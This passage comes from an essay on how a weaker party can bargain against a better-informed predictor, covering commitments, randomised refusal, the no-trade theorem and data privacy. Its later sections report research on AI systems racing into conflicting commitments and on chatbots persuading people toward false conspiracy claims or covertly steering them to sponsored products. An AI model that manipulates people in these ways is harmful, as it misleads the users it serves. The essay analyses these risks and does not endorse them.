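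The seller can get around the bet by paying the friend to cancel it. If the car sells for $7,000, the friend gets nothing, so the friend should be willing to cancel for a small fee. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all out is too expensive.

Negotiators more often limit their own authority. A board of directors may authorise its agent to pay no more than $16,000, and if the board can't meet again for months, the agent can't raise the offer. Union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks, so that the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted a low offer. Governments make public statements that would make any concession humiliating. These promises work only if the public learns what was agreed, so an opponent may insist on secret talks. A negotiator can also make a final offer and then become unreachable, so that no reply can change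 her mind.

All these devices require the other side to see the commitment and believe it. They can also fail if the other side commits itself before it finds out. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, where a signed offer binds its sender at once but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 and the seller signs at $19,000 on the same day, both are bound and there is no sale.

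A predictor can work out whether the weaker player will give way, so she hardly needs to advertise a real commitment. But it may also foresee that she is about to commit, and fix its own price first. Firms have better ways to commit than their customers do. A shop can deny its staff the power to change prices, and can truthfully say that an exception for one customer would mean an exception for everyone. Someone who buys a car every ten years has no reputation for firmness to protect.

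### Why rules suit someone who judges badly

A rule can help the weaker player even if it doesn't affect anyone else, because she may choose worse without it. *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (Heiner, 1983) gives a condition for when this happens. The condition compares never taking an action with taking it whenever it seems right.

Suppose a dealer keeps offering the buyer extras, such as an extended warranty. Let π be the share of offers that are good for her, *g* her gain from accepting a good one, and *l* her loss from accepting a bad one. She accepts good offers with probability *r* and bad ones with probability *w*. Judging each offer separately earns her π*rg* − (1 − π)*wl* on average, and always refusing earns her nothing. Her own judgement is therefore better than the rule only if

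*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − π)/π.

The left side measures how reliable she is, and the right side is the minimum reliability she needs. Suppose one offer in ten is good, a good offer gains her $300, and a bad one costs her $200. To do better than refusing every offer, she must be more than six times as likely to accept a good offer as a bad one. If she accepts 80% of the good offers and 20% of the bad ones, her ratio is only 4, and she loses an average of $12 per offer. If she still accepted 80% of the good offers but only 10% of the bad ones, her ratio would be 8, and she would gain an average of $6 per offer.

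Heiner traces unreliability to a gap between a person's competence and the difficulty of the problem. As the gap widens, fewer actions pass the reliability test, and behaviour becomes more rigid and easier to predict. The website Living Economics points out that such a limited repertoire leaves out actions that would help in rare conditions.

A predictor can deliberately widen the gap by learning which bad offers look good to her, which raises *w*, and by making fewer good offers, which lowers π. Both changes favour the rule. If only one offer in twenty is good, she needs a ratio of almost 13. The rule also makes her more predictable, but that does no harm if the predictor can't profit from knowing it. For example, a seller gains nothing from knowing that a buyer always refuses warranties. Predictability does harm her in a hiding game, where a seeker who knows she always hides on the Left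 can find her every time.

### Rules, standards and working up to the edge

Lawyers have long debated the same choice. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do it in advance for a rule, while a court does it afterwards for a standard. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often.

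By this reasoning, the weaker player should follow rules for sales calls and use her judgement for a once-in-a-lifetime decision. Against a predictor, she has a further reason to prefer rules. If her standard is to accept only reasonable prices, she has to decide what is reasonable while the seller is talking to her.

The usual objection to rules is that they fit their purpose badly. Duncan Kennedy noted in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that a rule catches some innocent conduct and misses some guilty conduct, and that people acting in bad faith can go right up to the line. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals began making deposits just below that amount. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up deposits to avoid a report, in effect backing up the rule with a standard about intentions.

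The car buyer's maximum price has both faults. Suppose she doesn't know what the seller could get elsewhere, and thinks any amount between $6,000 and $10,000 is equally likely. If the seller can sell to her at a profit, he predicts her maximum and asks for exactly that.

| Her cap | Chance of a sale | Her gain from a sale | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | $100 | Just under $100 |
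| $9,000 | 75% | $1,000 | $750 |
| $8,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $7,000 | 25% | $3,000 | $750 |

A cap of $8,000 suits her best, but it prevents half of the sales that could have left both sides better off and reduces their average combined gain from $2,000 to $1,500. The seller never asks for less than the cap, even if he would have settled for $6,000. If her rule covers only the price, he can also add a delivery fee, arrange a more expensive loan or take off the good tyres. A predictor is likely to be good at finding such gaps.

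### Refusing at random

A strict cap rejects a demand that is one dollar too high just as it rejects a demand for everything. When the predictor proposes how to divide $10, a strict cap means refusing any offer below $5. A predictor that expects this should offer $5. But if it demands $6 for itself, perhaps because it has a different idea of what is fair, both players get nothing. People in experiments are less strict. According to *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept $5, and they become more likely to refuse as the offer falls.

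Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this into an exact rule in an online novel, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes. If $5 is fair and the other side demands $6, the weaker player should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other side then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so it does better by asking for the fair $5. For a demand of $7, the limit is 5/7, and so on. The table assumes that the weaker player's probability of accepting is one percentage point below the limit.

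| Predictor demands | She accepts with probability | Predictor averages | She averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 82.3% | $4.94 | $3.29 |
| $7 | 70.4% | $4.93 | $2.11 |
| $8 | 61.5% | $4.92 | $1.23 |
| $9 | 54.6% | $4.91 | $0.55 |

A predictor trying to maximize its money still asks for $5. If it asks for $6 anyway, she gets $3.29 on average, whereas a strict refusal would leave her with nothing. The post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who forces the other to swerve gets 5, and a fair outcome is worth 2. If the other driver won't swerve, she can swerve 97% of the time, because a 3% risk of a crash is enough to lower the other driver's average to 1.85, less than the fair outcome is worth.

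To use the rule, she has to know how much the other side stands to gain. If she has no idea, the same post advises her not to give in at all. Needing this information seriously limits the rule for the weaker player, who usually knows less about the other side's payoffs than the other side knows about hers. The car buyer can't tell whether $8,000 is an equal split or leaves the seller with almost nothing.

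Her refusal also has to be final. Readers of the post noticed that a predictor could demand $9 and, if she refused, offer an equal split. With the probabilities in the table, the predictor would average $7.18 and she would average $2.82. She could ignore all later offers, but then she would miss good ones that the other side made honestly, for example because it had learned that its alternative was worse than it had thought.

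*Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-hand account of trying the rule at work. Before a performance review, an employee told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with a probability of 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll, so he had to trust the employee to leave if it went the other way. One reader warned that in most workplaces this would permanently damage trust.

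### When the predictor foresees the roll

Yudkowsky's rule works against an opponent that predicts the weaker player's strategy, but not against one that predicts her actions. Suppose she draws a random number to decide which demands she will accept, and the predictor knows the number before it makes its demand. About 55% of the time, she will accept even a demand for $9, so the predictor demands $9. Otherwise, it demands the most she will accept. She never refuses a demand, and on average the predictor gets $7.69 and she gets $2.31.

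She can't fix this by changing the probabilities. If there is any chance that she will accept $4, a predictor that sees the draw can wait for those occasions and then demand the other $6. If she always turns down less than $5, there are no such occasions, and a predictor that wants money offers $5 every time. She could instead decide by rolling a die after the demand arrives, as long as the predictor can't foresee how it will land.

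Outright refusal has its own risk, which Parfit illustrates in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people live on an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim ends this by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. One day the bully forgets this and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, the bully carries out the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it at that moment. A weaker player who relies on outright refusal could lose everything at stake if the predictor makes a mistake.

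### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets more, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions as bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever these are likely to work and give in to any threat they find credible. Because such an agent adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about, it can gain by committing before it learns what the other side has done, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

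In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of what counts as bullying. One thinks nobody should demand more than their share under the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, in which each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. They meet years later and find that they have locked themselves into a war.

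The two standards can differ quite a lot. Suppose the systems, A and B, have $10 million to divide, but B can't use more than $4 million. The Nash solution gives A $6 million and B $4 million, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $7.14 million and B about $2.86 million. If each insists on the standard that favours it, they demand about $11.14 million in total, even though neither asks for more than its own standard allows.

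Yudkowsky objects that such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. An agent that follows his rule responds to a demand for $6 the same way no matter when the other side committed to it, so committing early gains nothing. The rule would also make war over the $10 million less likely. If B demanded $4 million, A would accept with a probability just under 71%.

Kokotajlo replies that agents that deserve to be called rational will probably manage something like this, but he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will. Developers may base them on standard game theory, in which each player best-responds to the other, or the systems may learn to best-respond early in training. They could then enter the race before they were capable enough to see a way out.

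Other critics doubt that better reasoning is enough. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that both sides are in much the same position. The target wants a policy of ignoring threats so that nobody bothers to make them, and the threatener wants a policy of ignoring the target's policy so that the target gives up resisting. Either policy works if the other side adapts to it, but both sides suffer if neither adapts. This seems to me the most serious objection, because Yudkowsky's rule doesn't force the other side to care about its average payoff once it has committed.

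### Making a collision less costly

Two sides that can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make conflict less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way they bargain that leaves neither side worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back, and can send either an army or an unarmed leader. A country that sent only its leader would lose badly to one that sent its army, so by default both send armies.

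The two parliaments can do better by giving their commissions matching instructions, which bind each commission only if the other has them too. The commissions may send only leaders, but must act as if a clash between leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions then face an exact copy of the original game, so they should make the same demands as before. The table gives the real payoffs to the two countries.

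| What the commissions do | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only outcome that has changed is war, which is now harmless. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments need to assume only that the commissions ignore any option that is always worse than another option, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions will make demands.

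The instruction to dread a clash is essential. If the commissions treated a clash as harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1, so a country that would otherwise have got 2 would have a reason to reject the agreement.

In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two ways that such systems might make conflict less harmful. They could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Or an AI could have a *surrogate goal*, an extra, fairly harmless thing to care about, so that anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten that goal instead. In the agenda's example of what might go wrong without such measures, two AIs each lock their successors into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

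The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being pushed to, but thinks that hasty early commitments could rule them out. One side may also become greedier once conflict does less damage. An AI that would have demanded 50% when a war was possible might demand 60% when the war is only a simulation. Its opponent should therefore join only if it can verify that the demand would have been the same without the improvement. The two sides might also prefer different improvements, and then they would have to bargain over which to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that renegotiate whenever their original demands would have led to a bad outcome. According to the Center, the paper identifies conditions under which each side would choose to take part and would end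 up no worse off than if it had conceded. Those conditions include assumptions about what each side believes the other would do if it refused to take part.

These agreements mostly don't change the predictor's bargaining advantage, but some of them help the player who would have lost. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players pay each other. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver also has a third option, which gives that driver 0 and the other 8. The driver wouldn't normally choose it, but it produces the largest total payoff.

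The drivers sign a contract and then each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The contract translates what they wrote into real actions and payments, so that every payoff moves halfway towards 5. For example, if only one driver writes "dare", they use the third option and divide the 8, giving 5 to the driver who wrote "dare" and 3 to the other. The structure of the game stays the same, so they should write down what they would otherwise have done. A weaker player who was always going to swerve now gets 3 instead of 1, and the predictor still gets 5.

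### Does the less intelligent side win the race?

Schelling thought that intelligence is often no advantage in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more convincing if his eyes are bloodshot, and a clever negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is. A threat of mutual destruction can't deter an opponent who doesn't understand it. Kokotajlo's argument also seems to favour the simpler side, because it depends on how little each side knew about the other when it committed. The person who beat the program that could simulate her by writing 9 had this kind of advantage.

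A commitment protects the weaker player only while the more intelligent side is willing to adapt to it. A predictor can decide not to look at her commitment, or can send a representative who has no authority to change the offer, as companies do with their customer service staff. If the predictor follows Yudkowsky's rule, she gains nothing by demanding more than half. A more capable side may also commit faster and prove its commitments more easily. Kokotajlo notes that an AI could bind itself just by changing its own code, which a person can't do.

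The weaker player also knows less about what to demand. If the car buyer commits first, she has to guess what the seller could get elsewhere, whereas a seller who commits first and knows her limit doesn't have to guess. Her best cap is $8,000, which earns her $1,000 on average. If she knew what the seller could get elsewhere, she could set her cap just above that amount every time and gain almost $2,000 on average.

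## When is it best to refuse to deal at all?

The car buyer doesn't need to commit herself if she can buy elsewhere. Suppose another dealer sells the same car for $8,500. She would gain $1,500 there, so she will turn down any price above $8,500 here, even without a bet or a promise. A seller whose software predicts this will ask for about $8,400 instead of $9,900. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it declines to deal.

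Refusing to deal often has the same payoff whatever the predictor does or knows, so it can protect the weaker player even against action prediction, which randomising can't do. In the hiding game, she loses 0.75 a round even with the best possible mixture, so she should decline to play if she can. But the predictor will search whether or not she agrees. People can decline bets, purchases and conversations, but they can't decline a burglary or a cyberattack. Threats fall in between, because she can refuse to pay a blackmailer, but the blackmailer then decides what happens to her.

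### When an offer is bad news

Suppose a stranger offers her an even bet of $100 on a football match, and she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning. The bet seems to be worth $20 to her on average. But the stranger has inside information that is right 90% of the time, and he offers the bet only when it suggests that she will lose. If she is going to win, there is a 10% chance that he makes the offer, and if she is going to lose, there is a 90% chance. Once he has made it, her chance of winning is only

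(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/7,

so she should expect to lose about $71. His information doesn't have to be that good. She should decline if it is right more than 60% of the time.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this argument, now known as the *no-trade theorem*. It has four premises:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
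- Before the new information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all.
- They agree on how to interpret the information, though they may disagree about how likely the various outcomes were to begin with.
- When they trade, it is *common knowledge* that everyone finds the trade acceptable. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

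Under these conditions, private information can't lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers over not trading. If all the traders dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

The last premise is the most demanding, as an example from the paper shows. A woman and a man can bet $1 at even odds, and a number from 1 to 5 is a clue to who will win. She can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and he can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5.

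| Number | How likely it is | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Suppose the number is 3. She knows it is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. He knows it is 2 or 3, which gives him a two-thirds chance. If they consider only their own information, both accept, and each expects to gain 33 cents from the other. Thinking one step further doesn't help her. He would bet whether the number was 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

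She has to think about what each of them would do at the other numbers. If the number were 1, he would know it and refuse. So when she knows only that it is 1 or 2, his acceptance means it is 2, and she should refuse as well. Likewise, she would refuse at 5, so he should refuse when he knows only that it is 4 or 5. The only number left at which both accept is 3, where each has an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing to either of them and anyone who dislikes risk will turn it down. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

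The theorem doesn't apply to the used car, because the second premise fails. The car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so the seller has a good reason to sell it even if he knows nothing that she doesn't. A farmer who sells his crop in advance, in case the price falls, has a similar reason. Before accepting an offer from someone better informed, she should ask whether they would still want the deal if they had no special knowledge. For a bet between strangers, the answer is usually no, so she can decline without working through the whole chain of reasoning.

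### The two boxes

Unlike the stranger, who knew more than she did about the football match, a predictor may know more about her. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer that exploits this. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

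Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so on average the box is worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents to the seller.

A buyer who follows causal decision theory will still buy a box, because the theory treats the contents as fixed, like Death's choice of city. Let *p*₀ be the buyer's probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the probabilities that she predicted the first and the second box. The first box then contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is a half or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so buying it seems to earn at least 50 cents. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase is evidence about the seller's prediction, and the same box seems worth 75 cents.

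The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. One box would still seem worth at least $1.05, but the box the buyer took would contain about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so this much accuracy is realistic against people who choose in their heads.

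### Ways out of the offer

The simplest defence is to buy nothing. *Evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what one should expect after learning that one has done it, recommends this. A buyer who plans to decline but then takes a box will usually find it empty, because the seller tends to foresee the switch. Declining can still feel like a mistake, because a buyer who is sure of declining should expect both boxes to be full, and could apparently make $2 by taking one.

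Committing beforehand also works if the buyer can do it. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't, and add a second offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. A buyer who expects to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents, so paying 20 cents looks like a saving. The buyer is then certain to lose 20 cents, although turning down both offers would have cost nothing.

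One way to fix this is for the buyer to do on Tuesday whatever they would have wanted to commit to on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help with the original offer, which has no earlier decision to look back to. It also lets trivial decisions change the recommendation. In Newcomb's problem, the rule would switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one if the buyer had to decide whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor made its observations.

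Randomising is better than declining if the seller can't foresee the result. A buyer who tosses a fair coin to choose a box finds $3 half of the time and makes 50 cents on average. But the seller can adopt the rule from Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem and leave both boxes empty whenever she expects a coin toss. Suppose she can also empty the boxes when she sees the buyer take out a coin. A buyer who follows causal decision theory will then avoid the coin, choose a box deliberately and lose as before.

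The buyer could also keep most of causal decision theory but stop assigning a single probability to each box. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest considering several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judging each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so the buyer declines them, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This again uses the maximin idea, but applies it to beliefs instead of an opponent's moves.

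*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether a seller could really set up an offer of boxes that relies on predicting the buyer's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's best reply is that a seller can perfectly predict a computer program that doesn't randomise if he has its source code. A person is harder to predict, and she can also refuse the offer, which is easier than revising her theory of choice. She has reason to refuse because whatever the seller gains from the boxes, she loses, and a seller who predicts well would offer them only to gain.

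### Arguments too good to answer

An argument is also a kind of offer, and someone who argues much better than the weaker reasoner may be able to talk her into anything. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander defends a policy of not changing your mind in such cases, even when you can't say what is wrong with the argument.

Alexander used to read books of fringe ancient history, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's. Each book seemed obviously correct until he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct until he read the replies. He then tried other fringe authors and found them just as convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field, and now accepts what professors of archaeology believe.

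His justification is that an argument is evidence for a claim only if arguments that good are more common for true claims than for false ones. Suppose she gives a claim a 5% chance of being true. If a convincing argument is three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, hearing one should raise her estimate to about 14%. If a skilled arguer can argue equally convincingly for anything, her estimate should stay at 5%.

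Alexander accepts the objection that the policy also blocks true arguments. He notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange, so people there who followed the policy would reject it. He also thinks that only people who follow arguments to odd conclusions can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. He applies the policy himself only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, but suspects that most people should use it more widely.

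It can also protect people from respectable arguments. One of his readers gives the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The reader found that nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Pierce Butler, the only judge to dissent, gave no reasons.

Alexander's justification depends on whether false claims can be made to sound as good as true ones. There is now some experimental evidence on this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, which argued either for it or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. In one of the four experiments, a model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the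 theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. The truth did have one advantage, since 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Someone who refused to listen to the AI would have avoided being misled, but would also have missed the correction. Knowing the AI's instructions would have been more useful. When the researchers told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. How convincing the AI sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right, so choosing whom to listen to makes more sense than judging each argument by how persuasive it is.

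### How persuasive AI is

The evidence that an AI can persuade people by modelling them individually is fairly weak. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education and politics, among other things, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its side afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without this information they were 22% higher, which could have been chance. The study originally reported that the personal information made a significant difference, but after a correction in September 2026 the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07).

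In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and none of the personalisation methods they tried added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

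AI now also persuades better than experts do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The table shows how much further the AI moved opinions on British political questions.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
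|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

Participants who could give part of a £1 bonus to charity gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 12,988 participants in which chatbots arguing for immigration moved opinions about 50% further than the human comparison did.

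The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its claims would have been difficult to check as they arrived, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

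This suggests two defences less drastic than refusing to listen. The weaker reasoner can insist on short messages and take her time over them, or she can listen and put off the decision. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But waiting doesn't help if she has already donated or bought something.

She also has to notice that someone is trying to persuade her. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of these chatbot users noticed any bias. When the chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label,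 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop could have been due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide that it was promoting the books, 40.7% chose a sponsored one and 14.6% noticed a bias.

It isn't clear how much the chatbot's customers lost. When they were offered $1 in place of their book, they kept the book about as often as people who had used the search page. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

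### What refusal costs

A weaker reasoner loses least by refusing when the deal on offer is bad. If a seller who can predict a car buyer asks $9,900, she loses only $100 by walking away, although she and the seller together lose $4,000. But she may not be able to tell this seller from one who can't predict her and asks $9,000. If she distrusts all sellers, she will walk away from the second one too and lose $1,000.

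She also has to know what her outside option is worth, and the stronger side may know this better than she does. Suppose she thinks the best price elsewhere is $9,500 because she hasn't heard of the dealer who sells the same car for $8,500. A seller who can predict her asks $9,400. She accepts and pays $900 more than she needed to. An employer who knows what other firms pay has the same advantage over an employee who doesn't.

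The stronger side may be able to make the outside option worse. If the seller buys the other dealership and closes it, his price to her can go back up from $8,400 to $9,900, so closing it is worth $1,500 to him on this sale alone. She can still refuse, but now gets nothing if she does. A contract that forbids employees to work for a competitor similarly worsens their outside option in their next pay negotiation. In the story of the two boxes, the seller made 20 cents on Monday without selling anything, because the buyer expected to do worse on Tuesday if they didn't pay.

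## Does withholding personal data prevent exploitation?

A car buyer who can't buy elsewhere could still try to stop the seller from learning the most she would pay. If his software has no data about her, he has to quote her the price he would quote anyone. But that price may be higher than a personalized one, and he may infer something from her refusal to share data.

### Who gains from the data

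Suppose a seller with no costs faces customers whose values (the most each would pay) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If he charges everyone *p*, a share 1 − *p* of them buy, so he earns *p*(1 − *p*) per customer, which is largest at *p* = 1/2. The half who buy have an average value of 3/4, so they gain 1/4 on average, or 1/8 averaged over all customers. If he knows every customer's value, he charges each of them that amount, so everyone buys but he takes the whole gain.

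Partial information can help both sides. Suppose the seller learns only whether a buyer's value is above or below 1/2. He still charges the upper group 1/2, and they all buy. He charges the lower group 1/4, and half of them buy.

| What the seller knows | Buyers gain | Seller earns | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Whether each value is above 1/2 | 5/32 | 5/16 | 3/4 |
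| Every value | 0 | 1/2 | All |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) works out every way the gains from trade could be divided between buyers and a seller, depending on what the seller knows about the buyers. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) restates the three limits: buyers can't gain less than zero, the seller can't earn less than he would without data, and together they can't gain more than the goods are worth to the buyers. Any division within those limits is possible, so buyers in this example can gain anything from 0 to 1/4. The maximum is twice what they gain when the seller has no data.

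In a smaller example, eighteen people want an item. Six value it at $1, six at $2 and six at $3. Without data about the buyers, the seller's best price is $2, which earns the seller $24 and leaves the buyers a total gain of $6. Now suppose a platform sorts the buyers into three groups and tells the seller who is in each.

| Group | Worth $1 | Worth $2 | Worth $3 | Prices that earn the seller most |
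|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $1, $2 or $3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $2 or $3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $2 |

If the seller picks the lowest of these prices each time, everybody buys and the buyers gain $12, but if he picks the highest, they gain nothing. He earns $24 either way, so the same data can double the buyers' gain or wipe it out, depending on how he breaks ties. A seller who collects his own data has no reason to sort people this way, because it earns him nothing extra.

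### When silence is bad news

Withholding data works badly when other people gain by sharing theirs. Suppose drivers' expected insurance claims are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 a year, and a tracking device can prove each driver's figure. Insurers compete, so they charge what they expect to pay out. If nobody uses the device, everyone pays $500. Drivers who cost less than $500 have a reason to install it. The rest cost $750 on average, so their premium rises to that, and those who cost less than $750 install it too. This continues until only the worst drivers go without it. Economists call the process *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

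Unravelling stops early if disclosure is unpleasant enough. If the device costs each driver $50 in trouble and lost privacy, the worst 10% of drivers stay silent and pay $950 each. If it costs each driver $200, the worst 40% stay silent and pay $800 each.

Buyers have less reason to disclose their data when a single seller sets prices to suit himself. A buyer who proves that her value is 0.3 pays 0.3 and gains nothing. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023) showed in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* that buyers who control their data can still do better than they would without personalised pricing, provided they can prove part of the truth. In the example above, buyers might be able to prove that their value lies between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on, while those above 1/2 say nothing. The seller's best price for each group is then the bottom of its range, so everybody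 buys. A buyer with a value of 0.4 pays 0.25, whereas without personalised pricing she would buy nothing, and buyers above 1/2 pay 1/2 in both cases. Buyers gain 1/6 in total and the seller earns 1/3, both more than without data.

When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers. A buyer who only slightly prefers one of two shops can prove this to the one she likes less. That shop then offers her a low price, which the other has to meet. Buyers who strongly prefer one shop disclose nothing.

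Liu, Lu and Wang (2026) are less optimistic in *The Source of Data Value*. In their model, two sellers trade through a platform that offers them a data service, disclosure always costs consumers some privacy, and sellers can't promise a good personal price beforehand. If only one seller has the service, consumers disclose nothing, because they would lose privacy without getting a better deal. The platform therefore can't sell the service to a seller by threatening to give it to a rival instead. But if both sellers have it and every consumer was already buying, disclosure by some consumers can raise the price for those who stay anonymous. Liu and colleagues propose capping the anonymous price at its level without any data, which leaves every consumer an option at least as good as before.

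### What other people's data reveal

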